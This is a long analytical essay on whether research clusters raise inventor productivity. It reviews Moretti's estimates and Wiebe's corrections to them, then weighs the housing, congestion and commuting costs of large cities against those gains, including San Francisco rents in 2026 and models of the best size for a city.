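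Moretti concludes that the best inventors gain most from having other inventors nearby. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because he ranked inventors by their patents over the whole period, and patents are also the outcome he was explaining. A productive spell in a large cluster would itself help lift an inventor into the top 1%. Still, if the pattern holds, an elasticity estimated from top inventors may greatly overstate what a typical researcher gains from being in a hub.

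The estimates also vary by field. The elasticity is 0.187 for computer science and 0.262 for semiconductors, compared with 0.108 for all fields together. These three figures omit the baseline for each city and year, which Moretti had to drop to treat fields separately. Inventors seem to gain mainly from others in their own field. When he added the average size of the other four local fields, its effect was small and not statistically significant, although semiconductor inventors did better where there were many computer scientists.

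One weakness is that Moretti observes inventors only in years when they patent, so the regression leaves out people who moved to a hub and then produced nothing. The result also depends heavily on the period over which he counts patents. The elasticity is −0.025 with monthly counts, 0.068 with yearly counts and 0.171 with three-year counts. Moretti thinks the rise suggests that his yearly figure is too low, since longer periods should capture more of the effect of hub size on whether people patent at all.

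Wiebe disagrees in his post *Moretti replication published in AER* (2026), arguing that no version of the data can capture that effect because none contains an inventor with zero patents. He adds that over short periods, a person's co-authors make up more of the measured cluster, and sharing a patent with them lowers that person's patent count, which pushes the monthly estimate down.

*Innovation Spillovers Firms Cities* (Jin, Kermani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap with different data. It links the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors to patent records, which shows where inventors were even in years when they patented nothing.

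### The inventors who moved

To check for sorting, Moretti compared people's patents before and after a move. If employers in big clusters hired people whose careers were already improving, those people's patents should have started to rise before they moved. He found no such rise. Patents jumped in the year of the move, and most of the gain remained five years later.

Wiebe found a coding error that kept this test from measuring the effect of moving. Moretti's figure has one estimate for each year before and after the move. The estimate for the year of the move should have used the inventor's cluster size in that year alone, but the code used the inventor's current cluster size in every year of the data. The jump therefore reflected the general correlation between cluster size and patents, which the test was supposed to check.

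Wiebe's version calculates how much each inventor's average cluster size changed with the move, then tests whether patents rose, year by year, in proportion to that change. An inventor who moved to a cluster ten times larger should gain more than one who moved to a cluster of similar size, and an inventor who moved to a smaller cluster should lose. Wiebe found no effect.

This result is consistent with cluster size having no causal effect, but Wiebe allows that the data may often record moves that never happened, which would dilute real gains until they were undetectable.

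Wiebe's appendix describes ways the data could record false moves. Fremont, in the Bay Area, appears under three region codes, so an inventor who stayed there could seem to move between regions. The cleaning code also removes suffixes from names, which merged a father and son, Paul H. Hamisch Sr. and Jr., into one inventor. Neither example shows how common false moves are, but the null result would be stronger evidence against a causal effect if the addresses were cleaner.

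A related figure in Moretti's paper, which uses all changes in cluster size and not only those from inventors moving, has a similar problem. According to Wiebe's post, the code treats an inventor's previous entry as if it were from the previous year, although inventors often skip years. When Wiebe corrects this, the estimate is no longer significant.

### The instrument

Moretti used an instrument to deal with reverse causation. Many firms have laboratories in several cities, and a firm that expands nationally tends to expand in each of them. In 1996 Microsoft had three computer science inventors in Boston and was growing fast elsewhere. Its growth elsewhere predicts growth in the Boston cluster, but it should not directly affect the productivity of a Boston inventor who works for another company. For each inventor, Moretti added up this growth elsewhere over all the other firms in the cluster.

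He applied this instrument to yearly changes and got an elasticity of 0.049. Without it, he got only 0.016, and he attributed the gap partly to measurement error, which pulls estimates from yearly changes towards zero.

Moretti's instrument used year-on-year changes, which the code computed by subtracting the previous row of data from each row. Wiebe found that the data were not sorted by city, so the code had subtracted one city's figures from another's, and the instrument did not match its description. When Wiebe computed the changes within each city, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

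A statistically insignificant estimate does not show that the effect is zero, and a weak instrument can miss a real but modest effect. But Moretti relied on this test and the study of movers to argue that the correlation is causal, and at present neither supports that claim. Wiebe advises, "don't update too much on this paper."

Wiebe writes that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving hired him to extend Moretti's paper because it was the grantmaker's main evidence on agglomeration in technology when deciding what to fund in housing policy. He says Moretti did not answer a July 2023 email about the movers study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback.

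### Rochester after Kodak

Moretti also uses Kodak's decline as a test that does not depend on the movers or the instrument. In 1996 Kodak, the maker of photographic film, employed about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film. The number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007, and the city's cluster shrank by about half. Because the cause lay outside Rochester, the episode is close to an experiment that removes half of a hub.

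Moretti examined inventors who did not work for Kodak and did not patent in photography. Among those in the data in both 1996 and 2007, patents per person fell by about 19% in Rochester relative to other cities. (He reports 20.6%, which is the difference in logarithms.) The fall was larger with further controls, and it persisted when he left out industries likely to have supplied Kodak.

None of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns the Rochester analysis, although that analysis uses the same cleaned patent data. It is the strongest causal evidence left in the paper, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

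The effect is suspiciously large. A fall of 0.206 in log patents after a fall of about 0.49 in log cluster size implies an elasticity of roughly 0.4, six times Moretti's main figure. His calculations for Rochester, which do not follow the same people over time, give 0.13 to 0.25. Either Rochester was unusually sensitive to size or something else was also hurting its inventors. Xerox, another big local employer, was also in trouble in those years, though in one version of his analysis Moretti got a similar estimate after excluding its staff.

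The evidence also comes from a single city. However many inventors the regression includes, it covers only one Kodak collapse, and another city might have had as bad a decade for reasons unconnected with the size of its cluster. Growth may also not have the opposite effect of a collapse. The remaining inventors lost neighbours, but they probably also lost customers, local investors and possible future employers, all within a few years. Adding a hundred people to a healthy hub would not add customers, investors and employers at the same rate.

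Research on other sudden losses has found different results. Moretti cites several studies that found no positive spillovers, including Fabian Waldinger's 2012 paper on the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany. University science is arguably more like a small research field than Rochester's manufacturers are.

### Do the gains shrink in large clusters?

For a hub, whether the elasticity falls with size matters more than its average value. Moretti divided clusters into four groups by size and estimated an elasticity for each, from 0.070 for the smallest group to 0.082 for the largest. He concluded that the effect hardly varies with size.

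Wiebe identifies a mistake here too, in an appendix. The regression gave each group its own slope but the same baseline level of patents, so any difference in level between the groups showed up in the slopes. With a separate baseline for each group, the elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest clusters, 0.089 and 0.148 in the middle groups, and 0.143 in the largest. When Wiebe ranked clusters across all fields and years together, the estimates ran from about zero in the smallest group to 0.219 in the largest.

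On these figures, patents per prolific inventor rise faster with size in large clusters than in small ones, the opposite of diminishing returns. This fits one possibility Moretti raised, that size brings little until a cluster reaches a critical mass. It is harder to reconcile with the hump that Carlino and colleagues found for whole cities, though they measured patents per resident, while Wiebe measured patents per inventor within a field. There is also only one figure for the largest group, so the gains could level off somewhere within it, perhaps well below the size of the Bay Area.

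Like the other estimates, these elasticities are correlations, and they count patents without regard to quality. Moretti found that inventors in larger clusters also receive more citations per patent, but his code added 0.00001 to each figure before taking logarithms, to include uncited patents. This makes going from no citations to one count as much as a rise of about 40,000%, so the result depended almost entirely on whether a patent was cited at all.

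Wiebe used a method that needs no such constant, and corrected the way Moretti had divided citations among co-authors. Citations per patent then *fell* with cluster size, with an elasticity of −0.077. He suggests that firms in large clusters may file more low-value patents for use in lawsuits. In his estimates, total citations still rise with cluster size, but the elasticity is 0.08 for patents weighted by citations, compared with 0.12 for unweighted patents.

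### What if inventors were spread evenly?

Moretti used his elasticity, ε, to estimate how much American invention depends on hubs. He supposed that every city had the same number of inventors in each field, with the quality of inventors and firms unchanged, and that each inventor's output was proportional to cluster size raised to the power ε. In 2007, computer scientists in the Bay Area would have produced 23% fewer patents each and those in New Orleans 35% more. Since far more inventors lived in places where output per inventor would have fallen, the country would have produced about 11% fewer patents.

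The loss would be much smaller, at 2.5% of the total, if each cluster moved only halfway towards the average. Under the formula, halving a cluster of any size reduces each member's output by about 4.5%. Levelling the Bay Area completely would shrink its computer science cluster to less than a fortieth of its size. A funder choosing where to place a few dozen people is making a much smaller change than full or halfway levelling.

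In Wiebe's appendix, spreading inventors evenly would reduce national patenting by 9% if the elasticity is constant, and by 24% or 35% if it varies with cluster size. When he weights patents by citations, his estimates range from 12% to 24%. These figures assume that cluster size causes the differences in output. If it does not, spreading inventors out would not reduce patenting.

Moretti also left out changes in rents and travel times. He expects these to be modest, because the exercise equalises the number of inventors across cities, not the number of residents.

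### Which elasticity to use

Another recent study, *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026), reports that the arrival of top inventors has a causal effect on patenting by inventors who already live in a place. Its instruments draw on state taxes, because top inventors may move when taxes change, whether or not research in their new home is going well. They follow a method that the economist Timothy Bartik popularized, which predicts a local change from outside changes and each place's exposure to them.

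One objection is that a tax change may also alter how much existing inventors work or patent. The study is also about arrivals of top inventors, so its result would not carry over directly to adding a researcher of ordinary productivity.

Estimates for the wider economy vary too much to settle on one number. Moretti lists studies with elasticities as low as 0.01 and, for American manufacturing, as high as 0.2. Estimates based on the opening of large factories imply values above 1. He notes that the studies differ in their models, periods and industries.

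The most relevant values for a research cluster are these:

| Elasticity | Source | Extra output per person in a place ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect, which Wiebe's corrected tests do not rule out | None |
| 0.018 | All inventors, correlation (Moretti) | 4% |
| 0.029 | French density, with controls for sorting and reverse causation (Combes and colleagues) | 7% |
| 0.059 | Top tenth of inventors, correlation, on reproducible data (Wiebe) | 15% |
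| 0.143 | Top tenth of inventors in the largest clusters, correlation (Wiebe) | 39% |

Moretti's cleaning code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs. Wiebe rebuilt the sample so that it comes out the same every time, which gives a value of 0.059 in place of Moretti's 0.068.

For a typical researcher, a range from zero to about 0.07 is reasonable, and 0.03 is a fair single figure. That is close to the French estimate, which controls for both sorting and reverse causation, and lies between the correlations for all inventors and for prolific ones. The true value could be negative for less productive people, given the −0.035 in Wiebe's data, or well above 0.07 for exceptional people in a very large cluster. But the higher values all come from correlations or from Rochester, so a case for placing an ordinary researcher in a hub should not depend on them.

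## What does each extra resident cost a large city?

A researcher who moves to a large hub may become a few percent more productive, but will also pay more for a home and probably spend longer in traffic. The most careful estimates of how these costs rise with city size come from France. If a city of 100,000 people grows by 10%, its residents need about 0.3% more money to stay as well off, compared with about 0.8% in a city the size of Paris. Much of that money goes to landowners as rent, whereas nobody gains from time lost in traffic.

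### Why central house prices measure the cost of size

Adding up housing, fares, fuel and lost time for every household in a city would be very difficult, so urban economists look at the price of homes in the centre instead.

Suppose a city lies along one straight road, with all the jobs in the middle and identical homes stretching 10 km in each direction. Travel costs a commuter $100 a month for every kilometre between home and work, counting both money and time, so someone at the edge spends $1,000 a month on travel and someone in the middle spends nothing. If a central home cost only $600 a month more than one at the edge, people at the edge would gain by moving in, and they would bid up central rents until the gap reached $1,000. Residents 5 km out would spend $500 on travel and pay $500 more in rent than people at the edge. Travel and extra rent would total $1,000 a month for everyone.

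If the city grows until its homes reach 12 km from the middle, the longest commute costs $1,200, and central rents rise by $200, to $1,200 above those at the edge. Every resident's costs rise by the same $200, including those who pay mostly in travel.

Combes, Duranton and Gobillon (2019), in *The Costs of Agglomeration*, turned this reasoning into a formula. (Combes and Duranton had also worked on the 2010 study of density and productivity in France.) They define the elasticity of urban costs as the percentage by which residents' spending must rise to keep them equally well off when population grows by 1%. If travel costs at the centre are close to zero, then

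elasticity of urban costs = housing's share of spending × elasticity of house prices

with both terms measured at the centre. If central households spend 30% of their money on housing, and central prices rise by 0.2% when population rises by 1%, those households need 0.06% more money.

The formula assumes that people can move freely and that other goods cost the same everywhere. The second assumption looks reasonable, since research suggests that American grocery prices hardly vary with city size. Travel costs in the centre are low but not zero. In American metropolitan areas of at least a million people, the median resident within 2 km of the centre lives 3 km from work, compared with 11 km for those more than 20 km out.

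### House prices in 277 French cities

Average house prices would understate the cost of living in a larger city, because the average house in Paris is much further from the centre than the average house in Dijon. Houses in Paris cost about 54% more than in Dijon on average, but nearly three times as much at the centre.

Combes and colleagues therefore first estimated a central price for each of 277 urban areas, using 1.2 million house sales between 2000 and 2012. For each area, they fitted a line of price against distance from the centre and took the price at 1 km, adjusting for differences between neighbourhoods in income, amenities, geography and land use.

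They then compared these central prices across areas of different populations, holding constant land area, income, education and recent population growth. The elasticity of price with respect to population was 0.208, so a city with twice as many people on the same land has central house prices about 16% higher. Low house prices might themselves attract residents, which would distort the comparison, so they also predicted population from January temperatures, hotel numbers and nineteenth-century censuses. Most of the resulting elasticities were between 0.20 and 0.27.

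Separate records of building plots provide a check on this estimate. They give an elasticity of 0.597 for the price of land, which makes up about 36% of the cost of a new house in France. Multiplying the two gives 0.215, almost the same as the elasticity for houses.

The other term is housing's share of spending, which Combes and colleagues estimated from a national survey of household budgets. Their equation gives 16% in a city of 100,000, 27% in a city of a million and 39% in a city the size of Paris. Multiplying each share by 0.208 gives the first row of this table. The other rows use different elasticities of house prices.

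| Elasticity of urban costs | City of 100,000 | City of 1 million | City the size of Paris (12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, land area fixed | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| House prices respond more in larger cities | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.147 |
| Growth over 12 years, before housing catches up | 0.124 | 0.210 | 0.304 |
| City free to spread outwards | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.043 |

In the first row, the whole increase from 0.033 to 0.081 comes from the rising share of spending on housing, and the evidence for that rise is weaker than the evidence for the house-price estimate. In the raw survey data, households in areas of up to 200,000 people already spend about 29% of their money on housing, compared with 34–37% in Paris. Part of the gap between the raw data and the equation is due to income, because richer households spend a smaller share on housing and Paris has more of them. But among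 the versions of the equation that control for income, the one in which the housing share rises least with population gives an elasticity of about 0.047 for the small city, almost half as much again as in the first row, and about 0.076 for Paris, which is only slightly lower.

The second row is based on three or four cities, mainly Paris, whose central prices are high even for its size. The third uses changes within each city between 2000 and 2012, and has wide margins of error. A local boom can also raise house prices while attracting people, which would make population growth look more expensive than it is. Combes and colleagues think the higher figures mainly reflect slow building in France, where permits take time and towns rarely rezone land.

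### What a rising elasticity means for a large hub

If the elasticity of residents' costs rises with city size, each doubling of a city raises those costs by a larger percentage than the last, whereas a constant elasticity would give the same percentage each time. On the main French estimate, doubling a city of 100,000 people raises the spending that residents need by 2% to 3%, and doubling a city the size of Paris raises it by about 6%. If each doubling keeps raising output by the same percentage, as in the formula for a cluster's output, costs must eventually rise faster than gains.

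The elasticity also gives the cost of one extra resident, just as ε gave the spillover from one newcomer. In a city of 12 million, a newcomer raises the population by one part in 12 million, and raises each resident's costs by 0.081 times that proportion. Across all 12 million residents, the increase adds up to 0.081 of one person's annual spending. If residents spend €30,000 a year each, a newcomer costs the others a combined €2,430 a year. In a city of 100,000, where the elasticity is 0.033, the figure is €990.

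For a research hub, the population to use in these calculations is the whole region's, not the field's.

The table also suggests that the speed of building matters as much as size. If a city of a million people grows faster than its housing stock, its elasticity is more than twice the main estimate for Paris. When a city can spread, growth costs about half the main estimate at every size. A hub in a fast-growing region with little new housing is probably closer to the third row than the first, at least for a decade or so.

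### Traffic

Americans drive about as far in large urban areas as in small ones. Louf and Barthelemy (2014), in *How congestion shapes cities*, found an average of about 23 miles a day per person across 441 areas, with no clear trend by population. But larger areas have less road per person, as in Bettencourt's data, so the same amount of driving per person causes more congestion.

In 97 urban areas, the total time that drivers lost to congestion rose with population to the power 1.27, give or take 0.07. Delay per person therefore rose with population to the power 0.27, which makes it about 21% higher in an area with twice the population.

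Their model explains why the figure is not much worse. Each commuter weighs the pay at a job centre against the travel time, which lengthens as more people head there. When the main centre becomes too congested, commuters start choosing other centres, so the number of centres grows with the city. The model predicts an exponent of 1.32 for total delay, based on the growth in the number of job centres in American data, consistent with the measured 1.27. If everybody had to commute to one centre, the exponent would be about 1.9, and doubling the population would raise each person's delay by about 85%.

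Louf and Barthelemy conclude that higher wages will not make up for congestion in large, car-dependent cities. The exponent alone does not establish this, because it measures how fast delay grows with population, not how large the delay is. If people in an area of one million each lose 30 hours a year to traffic, the exponent implies about 56 hours in an area of 10 million. The extra 26 hours are about 1.3% of a 2,000-hour working year. Barthelemy's later work with Marquis suggests that this comparison of 97 areas at one date may not describe what happens to any one of them as it grows.

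### How a longer commute affects inventors

Lost time matters more to a research funder if it reduces research. *Commuting and Innovation* (Xiao, Wu and Kim, 2021) tested whether longer commutes do so, using American inventors whose employers moved offices within the same city. It estimates that every extra 10 km between home and work reduces an inventor's yearly patents by 5% and the quality of those patents, mostly measured by citations, by 7%.

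An office move lengthens some commutes and shortens others, for reasons that usually have little to do with any one employee. This makes it a better test of the effect of commuting than a comparison of people with long and short commutes, because people choose where to live. When the electronics company Teradyne moved its headquarters from Boston to North Reading in 2006, five of the ten inventors in the data ended up further from work and the other five closer. An earlier draft, by Xiao and Wu (2019), describes 3,445 inventors at 1,068 firms between 1997 and 2012, about a third of them in the Bay Area. The results did not depend on the Bay Area or any other single region.

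In that draft, an extra 10 km reduced the average inventor's output by 0.041 patents a year, compared with about 0.86 patents a year before the move. The most productive tenth of inventors produced about 10% fewer patents. The decline for the rest was less than 4% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. In Moretti's data, the most prolific inventors also seem to gain most from a large cluster, so the inventors who benefit most from a hub may also lose the most patents to a long journey across it.

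Xiao and Wu value a patent at $100,000, which they consider conservative, and estimate that each extra 10 km of commuting costs the employer more than $4,000 a year. The commuter also loses time, which they roughly value at $12,500 a year for somebody who earns $100,000 and travels an hour a day.

For a typical researcher, the estimated loss is large relative to the gains from a bigger cluster. With the elasticity of 0.03 suggested earlier, a cluster would have to be more than five times as large to offset a 5% loss of output.

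The true loss may be larger than 5%, because the study covers only people who kept both their home and their job after the move. Inventors whose offices moved further away were more likely to leave the firm, and those who stayed probably minded the journey least. But the loss may be smaller today, because the data end in 2012, before remote work became common, and a researcher who goes to the office twice a week should lose less than one who goes every day. Inventors whose offices moved closer did not patent significantly more, so a funder should not expect to gain 5% by moving an office 10 km towards its staff.

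Travel time also affects who works together. Koh, Li and Xu (2021), in *Subway, Collaborative Matching, and Innovation*, studied the growth of the Beijing subway between 2000 and 2018. When travel time between two parts of the city fell by an hour, joint patents between them rose by 15% to 38%, mainly because highly productive inventors found more partners. An hour is an unusually large saving, but the result suggests that congestion reduces the benefits of a hub as well as its residents' free time. Two researchers on opposite sides of a congested region may gain little from being in the same cluster.

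### San Francisco rents in 2026

Costs can rise quickly in a city that builds little housing, as they have in San Francisco. *San Francisco rent prices hit new records, holding above the $4,000 mark* (Song, 2026) reported in early July 2026 that the median rent for a one-bedroom flat had passed $4,000 a month for the first time. By November it was $4,410, according to figures from the rental company Zumper in CBS News' *San Francisco one-bedroom rents up 26% in a year*.

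| | Median one-bedroom rent, November 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $4,410 | +26% |
| San Jose | $2,880 | +7.5% |
| Oakland | $2,120 | +8.7% |
| United States | $1,526 | +1.7% |

Another rental company, Apartment List, reports a lower rent for San Francisco but nearly the same growth. World Journal's *漲幅26% 金山9月房租創近10年新高 灣區多地跟著飆漲* (2026) gives the company's September median as $3,920, up 26% in a year, with rises of 13% in Oakland and 4% in San Jose. Adjusted for inflation, the San Francisco rent was still below its 2018 peak of about $4,300.

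Zumper partly blames hiring by AI companies, combined with a shortage of new homes. San Francisco added 2,669 homes in 2025, about 26% below its ten-year average, according to city planning data in World Journal's *AI人才湧入 舊金山單房公寓月租飆破4430元*. The shortage may not be the whole explanation, and *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that some people in the city think the causes are more complicated.

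The French estimates also suggest that something other than population is pushing up rents. With a price elasticity of 0.208, a rise of 26% would require the population to triple. Even with the short-run elasticity of 0.78, the population would have to grow by about a third, which no large city does in a year. Higher incomes are a more plausible cause. In the French data, cities with 1% higher average incomes had central house prices about 1.57% higher, so a 26% rise in prices would correspond to incomes about 16% higher. This correlation across cities cannot show what caused San Francisco's rise, but it suggests that the cost of an extra resident depends on how much that resident can pay.

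San Francisco had very few vacant rental homes to begin with, and its rental vacancy rate fell from 3.8% to 2.6% in the year to September, according to Apartment List. The company's *National Rent Report* gives a national rate of 6.9% for November. When so few homes are available, a modest number of well-paid arrivals can raise the asking rent on all of them.

These medians measure the cost of city size less precisely than the French prices do. A one-bedroom flat in San Francisco costs $2,290 a month more than one in Oakland, or about $27,500 a year. Spread over 230 working days, that is about $120 a day, which is a lot to pay to avoid a commute across the bay, so some of the gap must reflect better flats, preferred neighbourhoods or other attractions. A researcher willing to live in Oakland can avoid much of San Francisco's rent in return for more travel, so counting both a central rent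 and a long commute for the same researcher would overstate the cost.

Asking rents are also a poor guide to what long-standing tenants pay, because rent control covers most of San Francisco's rented homes. A researcher who arrived years ago may pay far less than the median, but a new recruit pays the current price, which is what matters when deciding whether to add somebody to the hub.

### Real costs and transfers

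The median annual rent for a one-bedroom in San Francisco rose by roughly $11,000 between 2025 and 2026. In Duranton's terms, that rise is a transfer from tenants to landlords, while time lost in traffic, extra fuel, lost research and the labour needed to build homes are real costs.

Most rents are part real cost and part transfer. In France, about 36% of the cost of a new house goes on land, which is a transfer to the land's previous owner. The other 64% pays mainly for construction, which is a real cost. If the rent on an existing flat rises because more people want to live there, the whole increase is a transfer, since nothing has been built. Combes and colleagues point out that homeowners gain when house prices rise, but still regard those prices as the right measure for somebody choosing where to move.

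When the city in the straight-road example grows from 10 km to 12 km, existing residents stay where they are and their journeys get no longer. They each pay $200 a month more in rent, all of which goes to landowners. The long journeys from the new edge fall only on the new residents who live there. Most of the €2,430 that a newcomer costs other residents in a city the size of Paris may therefore be a gain to landowners.

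Congestion is different because newcomers slow everybody else down. With an exponent of 1.27 for total delay, each newcomer bears the average person's delay and adds 0.27 times that amount to other people's combined delay. If the average is 50 hours a year, a newcomer adds 13.5 hours a year to other people's delay, worth about $675 at $50 an hour. This rough figure leaves out pollution, but it suggests that the real cost to others is much smaller than the increase in their rents.

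An account of the costs to society should therefore consist mainly of lost time, building costs and lost output. It should still consider transfers, because they can have real consequences. San Francisco landlords served more eviction notices as rents rose, and a tenant who has to move further out may face a longer commute for years. Expensive housing can also keep people out of places where they would have been more productive. Many people would also care that the money moves from tenants to property owners, who are often richer.

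The whole rent increase is a cost to the researcher who pays it, or to a funder whose salaries cover it. A funder may have to pay more than the increase, because salaries are taxed. If tax takes 35% of each extra dollar of salary, an employer has to raise pay by about $17,000 to cover an $11,000 rise in rent. The extra $6,000 is also a transfer, to the government, but the funder can't use it to hire anyone.

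## At what size do the costs overtake the gains?

Nobody can yet say with confidence at what size a city's costs overtake its gains. Such a size exists only if costs per person rise faster with population than gains per person do. Many published estimates meet that condition, but only narrowly, and reasonable choices among them put the best size for a city at 200,000 people or at 11 million. Because the gap is narrow, a city can be far from its best size and lose little.

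### Henderson's model

In *The Sizes and Types of Cities* (1974), J. Vernon Henderson asked whether market forces produce cities of the best size. In a 1972 draft, he assumed a featureless plain with unlimited land, where workers and capital could move freely between cities.

In a later version of the model, everybody works in the middle of a circular city. If every home takes up the same amount of land, the city's area grows in proportion to the number of workers, n. The radius then grows with the square root of n, and so does the average journey to work. Income per worker meanwhile rises with the elasticity ε. After commuting, a worker has this much left:

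A·n^ε − C·n^(1/2)

A and C are constants that set the levels of income and commuting cost. If ε is below ½, the cost eventually grows faster than the income, so income minus commuting cost rises to a peak and then falls as the city grows. If ε is above ½, this difference keeps rising once the city is large enough. Typical estimates of ε for wages are far below ½.

Suppose that workers in a city of 100,000 earn $50,000 each and spend $3,000 on commuting, and that ε is 0.07. For the table, suppose also that residents share the city's land income equally, so rents cancel out and each worker bears the average travel cost.

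| Workers in the city | Income per worker | Commuting cost per worker | What is left | Effect of one more worker on all the others combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $47,000 | +$2,000 |
| 300,000 | $54,000 | $5,200 | $48,800 | +$1,200 |
| 720,000 | $57,400 | $8,000 | $49,400 | 0 |
| 3 million | $63,400 | $16,400 | $47,000 | −$3,800 |
| 10 million | $69,000 | $30,000 | $39,000 | −$10,200 |

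Workers are best off in a city of 720,000, although income per worker keeps rising at every larger size. They are exactly as well off in a city of 3 million as in one of 100,000, so even in this model, where costs climb steeply, people do about equally well across a wide range of sizes.

The exponent of ½ is derived from geometry rather than data, and it is probably much too high. Real cities have many job centres, and Duranton and Puga (2023), in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications*, found that Americans who live further from the centre travel only slightly further. They estimate that urban costs per person rise with an elasticity of about 0.07, and that slower traffic in larger cities adds another 0.04. The total of 0.11 exceeds their estimate of 0.08 for the gain in earnings.

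### Three different "best" sizes

Sarkar (2026), in the preprint *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, dropped the circular city and let both sides follow power laws. A city's total benefits are A·N^β and its total costs are C·N^γ, where N is population. Henderson's model is the case where β is 1 + ε and γ is 3/2. Dividing by N gives the net benefit per person:

A·N^(β−1) − C·N^(γ−1)

Net benefit per person peaks where a small increase in population raises benefits and costs per person by the same amount, so (β−1)·A·N^(β−2) equals (γ−1)·C·N^(γ−2). Solving for N gives the population at that peak. Doing the same for the city's total net benefit, A·N^β − C·N^γ, gives the population at which the total peaks. The city breaks even at the size where benefits equal costs.

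Sarkar's worked example uses β = 1.15 and γ = 1.90. The last column below starts from 1 million people as the best city size per person.

| Size at which | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit per person peaks | [A(β−1) / C(γ−1)]^(1/(γ−β)) | 1 million |
| The city's total net benefit peaks | [Aβ / Cγ]^(1/(γ−β)) | 5.58 million |
| Net benefit falls to zero | [A / C]^(1/(γ−β)) | 10.9 million |

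A best size exists only if γ is larger than β. If the two are equal and benefits exceed costs, net benefit per person keeps rising with city size. If γ is smaller, the formula for the peak gives a low point instead, and net benefit per person rises with size beyond it. A best size can exist even if benefits never level off. In the example, benefits keep rising faster than population, but costs rise faster still.

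The ratio between two of these sizes depends only on the exponents, because A and C cancel. The break-even city is (0.90/0.15)^(1/0.75) = 6^(4/3) ≈ 10.9 times the size that is best per person. Sarkar concludes from this that there is no single best size until someone decides what a city should maximise.

That is right, but the peak in a city's total net benefit is a strange target. In the example, residents of the city of 5.58 million each have 39% less net benefit than residents of the city of 1 million. The larger city's total is 3.4 times as high only because it has more people. If the same 5.58 million people lived in cities of 1 million, their total would be 63% higher than in the single large city. Growing a city until its total peaks makes sense only if the last people to arrive would have gained nothing anywhere else.

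### Do published exponents give a usable answer?

Sarkar applied the formulas to pairs of exponents published by other researchers, one for a benefit and one for a cost, and to new estimates for 102 Australian urban areas. Exponents alone give only ratios, so to get populations Sarkar assumed that a city breaks even at 40 million people. That is roughly the size of Jakarta, the world's largest city by a United Nations definition.

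| Benefit and cost | β | γ | Best size per person | Size where the total peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese GDP; people who commute for an hour or more | 1.16 | 1.30 | 449,000 | 17.7 million |
| American wages; traffic delay | 1.12 | 1.27 | 180,000 | 17.3 million |
| American wages; robberies | 1.12 | 1.38 | 475,000 | 17.9 million |
| Incomes and housing costs of the richest tenth of Americans | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.1 million | 18.3 million |
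| Incomes and housing costs of the poorest tenth | 1.01 | 1.11 | Less than one person | 15.6 million |
| Australian incomes; rents | 1.045 | 1.068 | Less than one person | 15.5 million |
| American wages; larceny | 1.12 | 0.98 | None | None |

A best city size of less than one person is plainly not a finding about cities, and Sarkar warns readers not to take these sizes as estimates. In the last column, many different costs lead to 15–18 million, but this agreement comes from the algebra. When β and γ are close, the total peaks at about e^(−1/β) of the break-even size, which is around 40% for any ordinary β. With a break-even size of 40 million, the peak is therefore about 16 million whatever the data are. If the break-even size were 100 million, the column would read 39–46 million.

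The pairs also compare unlike things. Subtracting robberies from wages requires a price for a robbery, and the ratios hold only if that price is the same in every city. The price of traffic delay probably varies. Duranton and Puga find that the value people place on travel time has risen almost in step with incomes, so an hour lost in a high-wage city should cost more. Allowing for that would raise the exponent for traffic delay from 1.27 to about 1.38. Each pair also leaves out every other cost of city life.

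The Australian figures at least compare incomes, rents and journeys across the same places. The exponent for total rent was 0.024 higher than for total income, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.056, so the data do not show that rents outpace incomes. The exponent for commuting distance was clearly higher than for income, by 0.108, when Sarkar counted only journeys under 50 km. Including journeys of up to 250 km cut the difference to 0.017, which was not distinguishable from zero.

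The clearest Australian result is for per-head averages. The elasticity of average rent with respect to city population was 0.066, and that of average earnings was 0.029, a statistically solid difference. A city with twice the population therefore had rents about 4.7% higher and earnings about 2.1% higher. If rent takes 30% of earnings, the higher rent uses up 1.4% of earnings, so the tenant is still slightly ahead.

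In the formula, net benefit per person peaks when the ratio of costs to benefits is (β−1)/(γ−1), which for these tenants is 0.029/0.066, or 44%. On these exponents, a city where rent takes 30% would have to grow more than 40,000-fold to reach that share. That number isn't believable either, because a peak calculated from two nearly equal exponents is unreliable.

### Why a small gap makes the best size so uncertain

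On a graph with logarithmic scales, benefits and costs are straight lines with slopes β and γ. The closer the slopes are, the smaller the angle at which the lines cross, and the further a small shift in either line moves the crossing. All of Sarkar's formulas raise A/C to the power 1/(γ−β), and this exponent becomes very large as the gap between the slopes shrinks.

| Source of the exponents | Gap | Effect on the best size of benefits 10% higher |
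|---|---|---|
| Sarkar's worked example | 0.75 | 1.14 times as large |
| Henderson's model with ε = 0.07 | 0.43 | 1.25 times as large |
| American wages and traffic delay | 0.15 | 1.9 times as large |
| Duranton and Puga | 0.03 | 24 times as large |

Sarkar's example gives tidy ratios because its gap is far wider than the measured ones. Economists do not know the level of urban benefits or costs to within 10%, so with a gap of 0.03 they cannot calculate a city's best size. The gap itself is also uncertain. Duranton and Puga consider gains as low as 0.04 and costs from 0.09 to 0.13, so their gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09.

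French estimates of urban costs raise the same problem. Combes and colleagues found that the elasticity of costs rises with population, from 0.04 at about 200,000 people to 0.08 at about 11 million. Those figures happen to match Duranton and Puga's two estimates of the gain in earnings. The lower estimate counts only the rise a worker gets soon after moving to a larger city, and the higher one adds what the worker learns there over the years. Counting that learning therefore moves the size at which costs overtake gains from that of Rennes or Reims to that of Paris.

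This comparison mixes French costs with American gains, and it treats rent entirely as a loss when much of it is a transfer to landowners. It therefore gives the best size for a tenant, which would be smaller than the best size for everyone together. Combes and colleagues also note that if people can move freely and costs still rise faster than wages, large cities must offer something else that people value, which neither elasticity includes.

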